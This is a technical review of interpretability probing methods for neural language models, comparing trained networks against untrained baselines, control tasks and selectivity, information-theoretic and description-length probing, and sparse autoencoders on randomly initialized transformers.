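| Tags | Labelled data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 2.9 |
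| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 5.4 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| CCG supertag | all | 71.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 7.7 |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

With all the labelled data, training the language model improved part-of-speech accuracy by only 2.9 points, but this nearly halved the error rate, from 6.2 to 3.3 percent. Even so, the untrained network was 93.8 percent accurate, so it would also have passed a 90 percent threshold for success set in advance. With 1 percent of the data, around 400 sentences, the trained model lost about 2 points of accuracy, while the untrained one lost 19 and did worse than guessing each word's most frequent tag.

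Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of labelled data identifies nearby words and memorizes the tags that go with particular combinations of them. To check whether the hidden states contained enough information for this, they trained probes to identify a word, out of about 1,000 options, from the hidden state at a different position in the sentence. The probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones.

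The trained language model kept a worse record of the neighbouring words than the untrained encoders did, so a better record does not explain its advantage at tagging. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained encoders do capture syntax, and this seems right. The experiment is weaker evidence about the untrained encoders, because it shows that a probe could have relied on neighbouring words but not that the tagging probe did. The sharp fall in accuracy with fewer labels does fit their explanation, since a probe can only memorize combinations it has seen.

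### Why a random encoder supports an accurate probe

It may seem odd that random weights don't scramble a sentence beyond recovery. Consider a single layer that multiplies a word's vector $e$, which has $d$ entries, by a random matrix $W$ with $D$ rows. If $D$ is at least $d$, then $We$ almost certainly determines $e$ exactly. Distances between words also survive. If the entries of $W$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then for any two words

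$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert We - We' \rVert^2 = D\sigma^2\,\lVert e - e' \rVert^2$$

The layer therefore multiplies all squared distances by the same factor on average. For a given pair of words, the actual factor typically differs from this average by at most about $\sqrt{2/D}$ of it, or 2 percent when $D$ is 4,096. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this kind of guarantee to many vectors at once.

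A layer's input can be recovered from an ordinary random layer nearly as well as from one designed to preserve distances. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two in nine image models, and switching to the distance-preserving kind changed its recoverability score by only 0.004 to 0.014. A layer's non-linear functions can still discard information, but Zhang and Bowman's word-identity probes show that a good deal survives in an untrained LSTM.

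The random layers preserve differences between words, so each word keeps a distinguishable code. Zhang and Bowman trained a probe on the random word vectors alone, before any LSTM layer. It scored 90.1 percent on parts of speech and 71.5 percent on supertags, almost exactly the scores from looking up each word's most frequent tag. The probe had in effect memorized those tags, using the random vectors to identify the words.

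The LSTM then mixes in the neighbouring words. Leaving out its gates and non-linear functions, the hidden state at position $t$ is

$$h_t = We_t + Uh_{t-1} = We_t + UWe_{t-1} + U^2We_{t-2} + \dots$$

where $U$ is a second random matrix. The previous word gets multiplied by $U$ once and the word before it twice, so the same word leaves a different trace at each distance. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, describe this as a form of positional encoding. An LSTM that also reads backwards picks up the words to the right in the same way. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, adding the first LSTM layer raised accuracy by 3.7 points on parts of speech and 13.8 points on supertags, which depend more on context.

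A probe that can read both a word and the one before it can learn from labelled sentences that "run" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "they". But it needs many sentences if the word vectors are random, because "cat" is then no more similar to "dog" than to "of", and what the probe learns about one noun doesn't help it with another. Training seems to fix this by giving similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. With all the labelled data, the language model's trained word vectors were barely better than random ones for predicting parts of speech (90.6 percent against 90.1). With 1 percent of the data, the trained vectors were 10 points better.

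### Random layers on top of trained word vectors

Conneau and colleagues kept fastText word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text, and randomized only the layers above them. Their encoders turned each sentence into a single vector, and they trained probes to predict ten properties of the sentence from it, using 100,000 labelled sentences for each property. Probes on one untrained LSTM encoder identified the tense of the main verb 89.2 percent of the time and the top-level structure of the sentence, from 20 possibilities, 71.8 percent of the time. After the same encoder was trained on English–French translation, the scores were 89.5 and 81.9 percent.

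One of Conneau and colleagues' results is hard to explain. For one task, they replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences with a word that didn't fit the meaning, and the probe had to identify the changed sentences. The untrained encoder scored 73.3 percent, slightly above the translation encoder, although knowing word positions should not help. They suggest that something else in the architecture is responsible. However, *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) reports only 49.7 percent on this task, no better than guessing, for a random LSTM with different word vectors, so the earlier figure may depend on details of the set-up.

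Wieting and Kiela mainly studied practical tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each of ten tasks, they compared the best of three kinds of random encoder with two trained encoders. On average, the best random encoders scored 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on a large set of human-labeled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Choosing the best random encoder for each task slightly favors the random encoders, and SkipThought used older word vectors. Training mattered more when the probe needed information about word order. SkipThought reached 69.4 percent at detecting sentences in which two adjacent words were swapped, compared with 62.9 percent for the best random encoder. Wieting and Kiela advise anyone who proposes a sentence encoder to compare it with a randomly initialized version of the same encoder.

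Random layers did less well under a stricter test from the same year. A parse tree connects each word in a sentence to the words it depends on, and the distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a single matrix $B$ that would make $\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$ approximate the tree distance between every pair of words $i$ and $j$. They then built a tree from the predicted distances and counted how many of its links were correct:

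| Representation | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Random LSTM layer over ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, best layer | 82.5 |

The random layer achieved about 39 percent of ELMo's improvement over a baseline that links each word to the next. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees it produced mostly departed from that chain in simple ways. Their probe probably leaves less room for memorization than Zhang and Bowman's, because one linear map has to fit the distance between every pair of words in every sentence.

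The gap does not show what the trained layers learned. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether structural probes identify abstract syntax or depend on other factors, and examines how the distance between two words in a sentence affects the probes.

### One accuracy, three comparisons

The same probe result can look very different depending on what it is compared with. The table uses results from Conneau and colleagues' LSTM encoder trained on English–French translation. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

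| Property | Accuracy (%) | Points above majority class | Points above untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.5 | 39.5 | 0.3 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 89.1 | 39.1 | 7.2 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 81.9 | 76.9 | 10.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 58.3 | 57.8 | −30.5 |

Raw accuracy alone does not support any of the three claims. If 95 percent of the sentences were in the past tense, a score of 89.5 percent would be worse than always guessing the past tense. Accuracy above the majority-class rate supports *encoded*, because the probe could not have achieved it without information about the particular sentence. Accuracy above the untrained encoder's supports *learned*. None of the columns supports *used*, because nobody changed the activations to see what would happen to the translations.

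Tense and object number have almost the same accuracy in the first two columns. With 10,000 test sentences, the difference between two accuracies of this size has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 0.3-point gap for tense is no evidence that training on translation made tense easier to read. The 7.2-point gap for object number is good evidence that training made object number easier to read. The encoder also became much worse at preserving the exact words, as Zhang and Bowman's trained encoders did.

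The fastText word vectors were trained even when the encoder was not, so they may have supplied the tense information that the random layers passed on. Conneau and colleagues got 89.1 percent on tense by averaging a sentence's fastText vectors, with no encoder. In 95 percent of their test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence, so an average works well if the word vectors carry tense. The gap between trained and untrained encoders in this experiment therefore measures what training the encoder added. Zhang and Bowman randomized the word vectors too, so their gap measures the effect of training the whole network.

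The comparison also requires an untrained network with the same architecture. Zhang and Bowman's forward-only language model scored 84.5 percent on supertags in its first layer, slightly below the untrained LSTM. But the untrained LSTM had access to words to the right and the forward-only model did not, so the lower score does not show that training was useless.

A small or negative gap between trained and untrained encoders can also depend on how much labelled data the probe has. On parts of speech in the first layer, Zhang and Bowman's autoencoder (the version with attention, trained on 63 million sentences) was 2 points behind the untrained LSTM when the probe had all the labelled data, but nearly 6 points ahead when it had 1 percent. Together, these results suggest that autoencoding taught the network something about parts of speech but also discarded details about words that a probe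 with enough labels could have used. With only the full dataset, the researchers might have concluded that it had taught the network nothing about them.

### Whether the untrained result is a mistake

One reply is that the probe on the untrained encoder is not wrong, since it could not have tagged new sentences with 94 percent accuracy unless the activations contained information about part of speech. This is true, but it makes the claim that a network encodes something much less interesting. If random networks encode almost anything that one can work out from a sentence, the base rate of true claims about encoding is close to 1, and we learn little from a successful probe. Training cannot add information about a sentence that wasn't already in it, but it can rearrange the information so that a simple probe can extract it from few examples, which is roughly what it means to say that training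 put part of speech into the activations.

To judge whether training taught an encoder about parts of speech, we need to compare its accuracy with that of untrained encoders. Suppose success means at least 90 percent accuracy on parts of speech with all the labelled data. Both of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs pass, as does the trained language model, so passing is almost no evidence of learning. If success instead means beating an untrained LSTM by at least 2 points, the language model still passes, but a random network probably seldom would, since the two untrained LSTMs differ by only 0.1 points. Two random networks are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, but the result is reasonable evidence that the language model learned something about parts of speech.

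Raw probe accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of what a network has learned, even if the conclusion drawn from it is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, in which researchers take a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Comparing against untrained networks addresses one part of the problem, and Hewitt and Liang addressed another by keeping the trained network and training the probe on random labels.

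### Untrained baselines for large language models

Recent studies of transformers have found gaps of very different sizes between trained and untrained models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They measured success by the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On statements about which class an animal belongs to, four kinds of probe all scored 1.0. When Bao and colleagues randomized the model's weights, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

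They conclude that the probes cannot create a direction for truth by themselves and that the direction comes from training. The evidence is strong for this dataset, although they report the comparison for only one topic and one layer. The contrast with grammar also makes sense, because a probe can learn from labelled sentences that "the" usually comes before a noun, and this helps with most new sentences. But the truth of "a trout is a fish" depends on a fact about trout that the statement doesn't supply and that labels for other animals may not reveal.

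*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports intermediate results for a method that looks for interpretable features in a model's activations without training a probe. Its score is again 0.5 for guessing:

| Model | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

According to *The Signs Were Always There*, the random models score above 0.5 because similarities between the input word vectors survive the random layers. The threshold for success matters a great deal. With a threshold of 0.75, none of the 175 features tested passed in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 passed in the random Mistral, a false-positive rate of about 6 percent. With a threshold of 0.6, the average score of all three random models would have passed.

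*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes probes that distinguish passages a language model has memorized from passages it has not. Averaged over the layers of Pythia-70M, a small model, the measured effect was 0.323 after training and 0.188 with random weights, more than half as large. A network with random weights has not memorized anything, so the probe must have picked up other differences between the passages. The pattern across layers also differed between the two networks. In the random network, the effect was largest in the first layer, at 0.327, and had disappeared by the sixth, at −0.042. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the sixth.

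## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang used what they called a control task, rather than a comparison with an untrained network. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict that label from the same activations. If a probe does as well on random labels as on real parts of speech, its high accuracy on parts of speech may only show that it is good at memorizing words.

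### Random labels for a small vocabulary

Hewitt and Liang assign each distinct word a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. They draw the tags with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, so neither task is easier just because one tag dominates.

Suppose a language has five words and three tags:

| Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | noun |
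| cats | noun | determiner |
| run | verb | noun |
| sleep | verb | determiner |

The test text is "the dogs run", "cats sleep", "the cats run" and "dogs sleep", ten words in all. A probe that can recognize each of the five distinct words can store any label for each, so it labels all ten words correctly on both the real task and the control task. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so here it is 0.

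Now consider a probe that can only tell determiners, nouns and verbs apart. It also labels the part of speech of all ten words correctly. But on the control task it has to give "dogs" and "cats" the same label, so it gets only two of the four nouns right, and likewise two of the four verbs. It also gets both occurrences of "the" right, so it scores six out of ten, and its selectivity is 100 − 60 = 40 points.

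A probe can solve the control task only by memorizing each word's label, because the label of "dogs" doesn't help predict the label of "cats". If "wolves" appeared in the test text but not in the training text, a probe might infer its part of speech from its similarity to "dogs", but it could only guess its control label. Control accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

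Hewitt and Liang also used a harder task, in which the probe finds the word that each word depends on in the parse tree. The control for this task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that had one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. A linear probe cannot compare two words, so the simplest probe for dependencies was bilinear, scoring each pair of words by $h_j^\top A h_i$ with a single matrix $A$. The table shows results in percent for ELMo's first layer. The last two columns show results for restricted probes, whose settings Hewitt and Liang chose by hand to get both high accuracy and high selectivity.

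| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Accuracy, restricted | Selectivity, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
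| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the MLP with one hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.6 points better at learning random labels, so its small advantage may come from memorization. On dependencies, the MLPs were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about parse trees, in which case an MLP may be the better choice despite its low selectivity.

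Making the probes smaller worked well. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP's control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6 percent, while its accuracy on parts of speech fell by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech, but greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at some strengths. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrict a probe but did little for the MLPs. It worked much better for the bilinear probe, raising selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 points and accuracy to 90.4 percent. This selectivity was more than twice that of the setting Hewitt and Liang picked by hand.

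The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found one cue for plurals and another for names and combined them itself. If so, the MLP made a distinction that the network may not make.

### What the control varies

The choice of measure changes which layer of ELMo looks best. These are the results for linear probes on parts of speech, including an untrained LSTM that Hewitt and Liang ran on ELMo's trained word vectors:

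| Activations | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Judged by accuracy, the first layer represents parts of speech better than the second, which is barely ahead of random weights, but the second layer has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, because it is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses their identities to guess the tags. They say the second layer is more selective for every probe they tried, but in their own figures the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependencies was higher on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

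Almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task. Compared with the untrained LSTM, the second layer scores only 0.3 points higher on parts of speech but 10.5 points lower on random labels. A layer could therefore become more selective by losing information about word identity, without learning any grammar. But a layer that only lost this information should also get worse at parts of speech. The second layer did not, which suggests that it holds some part-of-speech information in another form.

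The control task changes only the labels. The network, its activations, the type of probe and the sentences stay the same, so the control accuracy estimates how much the probe could achieve by memorizing words. It cannot show what training contributed, because the network is trained in both conditions. The untrained LSTM has a selectivity of more than 20 points, so even a large positive selectivity is poor evidence that the layers above the word vectors learned anything. Testing whether they did requires comparing the selectivity of a trained network with that of an untrained one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That may be a fair conclusion about encoding, but it does not establish that the network learned the property in training.

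Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is absent either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed the Pythia language models through training. Probes for two properties of the parse tree, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the tree, had negative selectivity at every checkpoint, because a linear probe can easily identify the word and hence its random label. But selectivity rose steadily during training. Control scores barely changed, so most of the rise came from better performance on the real task, which is evidence of learning.

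### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. We can't calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. A deliberately weak probe underestimates the information. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from the activations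 only if they contain the information.

Pimentel and colleagues then use the definition to criticize probing. The language model BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to words in different sentences. In principle, one could therefore recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. On this definition, saying that BERT encodes parts of speech means only that people can work them out from sentences, and the same is true of any untrained network that keeps different sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make the information easier to extract, but they leave measuring this to others.

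Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks themselves. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label everywhere, so the task is unlike real language. A table that stores the labels seen in training and gives new words the most common label solves the task as well as possible without learning any parameters. They also question why memorization should count against a probe, since people learn words partly by memorizing them. They reply to the point about mistakes with plural names that the MLP made fewer errors overall. That is a good reply if the aim is to measure information, but Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network or the probe had combined that information.

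*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity conflicts with other evidence. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a different test had indicated it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels must be absent from the activations. If the activations identify the word, and the word determines the label, a probe can predict the label from the activations.

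Pimentel and colleagues prefer a control that keeps the real labels but removes context by replacing each of BERT's vectors with one that depends only on the word. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits, fastText word vectors to 0.39, and random word vectors to 0.72. Random vectors removed 80 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 94 percent for BERT. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish, BERT's vectors seemed to contain 0.13 bits less information than fastText's, which is impossible in theory and reflects the difficulty of training a perfect probe on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues did not test an untrained version of BERT. A follow-up, *Pareto Probing* (2020), treats probing as a trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, because researchers can game either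 one alone.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to show that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representation come to the same thing. They write a probe's expected loss as

$$H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits them well, so they think Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid after all. They then subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task. The result is $I(T;R)$ plus an error, and this error has nearly the same form as the one in Pimentel and colleagues' measure.

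The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, so the equivalence does not cover Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In those tasks, the word determines the label, and a probe can identify the word from the activations. If the labels were independent, no probe could beat guessing on new text, but the MLPs scored about 93 percent.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment doesn't help much. They ranked more than 10,000 configurations of probes for multilingual BERT by both measures and concluded that the rankings agree closely. But the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that the accuracy and loss versions of either measure have similar correlations with each other, between 0.06 and 0.18. This may just mean that none of the rankings is reliable.

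### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any predictions, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are $K$ possible labels and $B$ batches, with $n_1$ examples in the first batch, the total length is

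$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the activations and label of example $j$, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the batches before batch $b$. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. If the probe finds the pattern after a few examples, most of the labels are cheap to send. Voita and Titov also tried counting the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with similar results.

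This measure separates real from random labels even when accuracy does not. On ELMo's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units scored 93.7 percent on parts of speech and 96.3 percent on random labels, so its selectivity was negative. But the code for the real labels was 173 kilobits long, compared with 302 for the random ones. On the first LSTM layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the word vectors with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the sizes, but the real labels had the shorter code for all ten.

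Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. The table shows five of their seven tasks. Constituent labelling names the type of a phrase, semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and the coreference task is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

| Task | Accuracy, random layer (%) | Accuracy, trained layer (%) | Kilobits, word vectors only | Kilobits, random layer | Kilobits, trained layer |
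|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Dependency labels | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Constituents | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic roles | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

Voita and Titov conclude that random layers gain at most half as much from context as trained ones, but whether this holds depends on the task and how the gain is counted. On parts of speech, the random layer saved 168 kilobits compared with the word vectors alone, which is 62 percent of what the trained layer saved. On constituents, it saved 12 percent of what the trained layer did.

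A short code alone is not evidence of learning. With the random layer, the code for parts of speech was still 38.5 times shorter than one that treats every tag as equally likely, compared with 58.8 times for the trained layer. Researchers who use description length therefore need an untrained network for comparison. The method remains in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

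### Control tasks in recent work

Some researchers still follow Hewitt and Liang's method closely. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word a random part of speech. Others shuffle the labels among the examples, which is a different test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way classification task, and shuffling the labels reduced the average to 0.332, almost exactly chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control probes also stayed at their baselines, while most of the real probes scored close to 1.

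Such a control can expose mistakes like test examples leaking into the training data, but it is of little use for detecting memorization. If each label is assigned to a single example, memorizing it does not help with new examples, so even a very flexible probe should score at chance. Hewitt and Liang give a word the same label every time it appears, so a probe that memorizes these labels can also score well on new sentences containing the same words.

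"Selectivity" has also changed meaning. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses shuffled labels and divides the difference in accuracy by the control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would score 26.0/71.2 = 0.37 on this measure. If shuffling had brought the control accuracy down to 10 percent, the same probe would have scored 8.7. Readers can't compare selectivities from different papers without checking how the researchers made the control labels and calculated selectivity.

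A good control randomizes the labels but still lets the probe use the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a model's activations from a given point in its written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Copying from earlier points succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which shows how well the probe can read positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so the probe can learn each position's success rate but not which activations succeed. Beating this second control is evidence that the probe can tell successes from failures at the same position.

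Other shortcuts call for different controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that predicts the labels from short strings of characters in the text, without using the language model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes that are the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, applied to new data. The flexibility of these probes is less of a concern, and the paper randomizes the direction as well as the labels.

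### Properties the task did not require

Even if memorization can't explain a probe's success, the network may not use the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In a comparison set of the same size, tense varied. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

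The table gives probe accuracy in percent for an LSTM encoder that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Random initial word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8 | 82.9 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Subject number | 78.8 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
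| Object number | 75.5 | 76.1 | 63.8 | 63.9 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed how well the probes could read it. Much of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes beat guessing even without them. Instead of calculating selectivity, Ravichander and colleagues kept the words that carry the property in the probe's test sentences out of its training sentences, so memorized labels would not have helped. All the encoders in this comparison had been trained, so it does not show whether training added the information or just failed to remove it. It also does not show that the networks would ignore tense in sentences where it varied. Testing that would require changing the activations.

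They also built an artificial task in which an encoder had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it far more accurately than chance. Encoders with fewer hidden units did about as well on the task but kept less information about the *c*, so the larger ones may have kept it simply because they had room.

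## Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers and with random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so a latent that is active on legal contracts can't come from memorized labels. Even so, a high-scoring description of that latent doesn't by itself show that the language model learned about contracts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained transformers.

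The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The published version has a more cautious title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), which makes a claim about the metrics instead of the autoencoders.

### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used five language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to a running vector at that position, and the autoencoders reconstruct this running vector. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

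| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings too | Random | Random |
| Step-0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Random, from before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise at every position |

For the re-randomized versions, they drew each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This preserves the scale of the trained weights, which can differ a good deal from their scale before training.

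The control has trained weights, but a word such as "the" enters the model as a different random vector each time it occurs. The activations therefore don't identify the word, so Heap and colleagues expected descriptions of the control's latents to do no better than chance.

They trained autoencoders at many layers of each version, each on 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the running vector has entries. All were TopK autoencoders, which keep the 32 most active latents at each position and set the rest to zero.

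### How fuzzing scores a latent

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages on which a latent was highly active and described what they had in common. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then read passages with certain tokens marked by special characters, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were ones that activated the latent.

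For example, if the description is "the colour black", marks around "Black" in "the Black Panthers" are correct and marks around "Panthers" are incorrect. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correctly marked passage above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect description should give about 1.

### Scores by model size and layer

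At every model size, the random versions' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Larger models had higher scores in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. In the three smallest models, scores fell in later layers for both the trained and random versions. They did not fall overall in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, the trained version scored lower in later layers.

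An appendix gives scores for two latents from each version at every fourth layer of the largest model. These are the averages, with eight latents behind each figure:

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings too | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

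With so few latents, differences below about 0.1 mean little. But the random versions did at least as well as the trained model in the later layers, where one would most expect training to matter.

If a latent passes by scoring at least 0.8, then 10 of the 16 latents from the trained model pass (63 percent), compared with 37 of the 48 from the three random versions (77 percent). If we take 77 percent as the false-positive rate, Dawid and Hartmann's formula gives a negative share of latents that reflect something learned, which is impossible. The difference in pass rates could be due to chance, since the samples are small. But the random networks may also be a poor guide to the false-positive rate in the trained one. If latents in a random network are unusually easy to describe, they will pass more often than those latents in the trained network that reflect nothing learned.

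The main result held up when Heap and colleagues varied the set-up. They used ten times as much text for two of the models, tried different dictionary sizes on a third, and repeated the experiment on the smallest model with five random seeds. They also trained a small autoencoder on the 1-billion-parameter model, with twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard autoencoder, but its interpretability scores were similar. So the scores failed to identify a bad autoencoder, just as they had failed to identify an untrained network.

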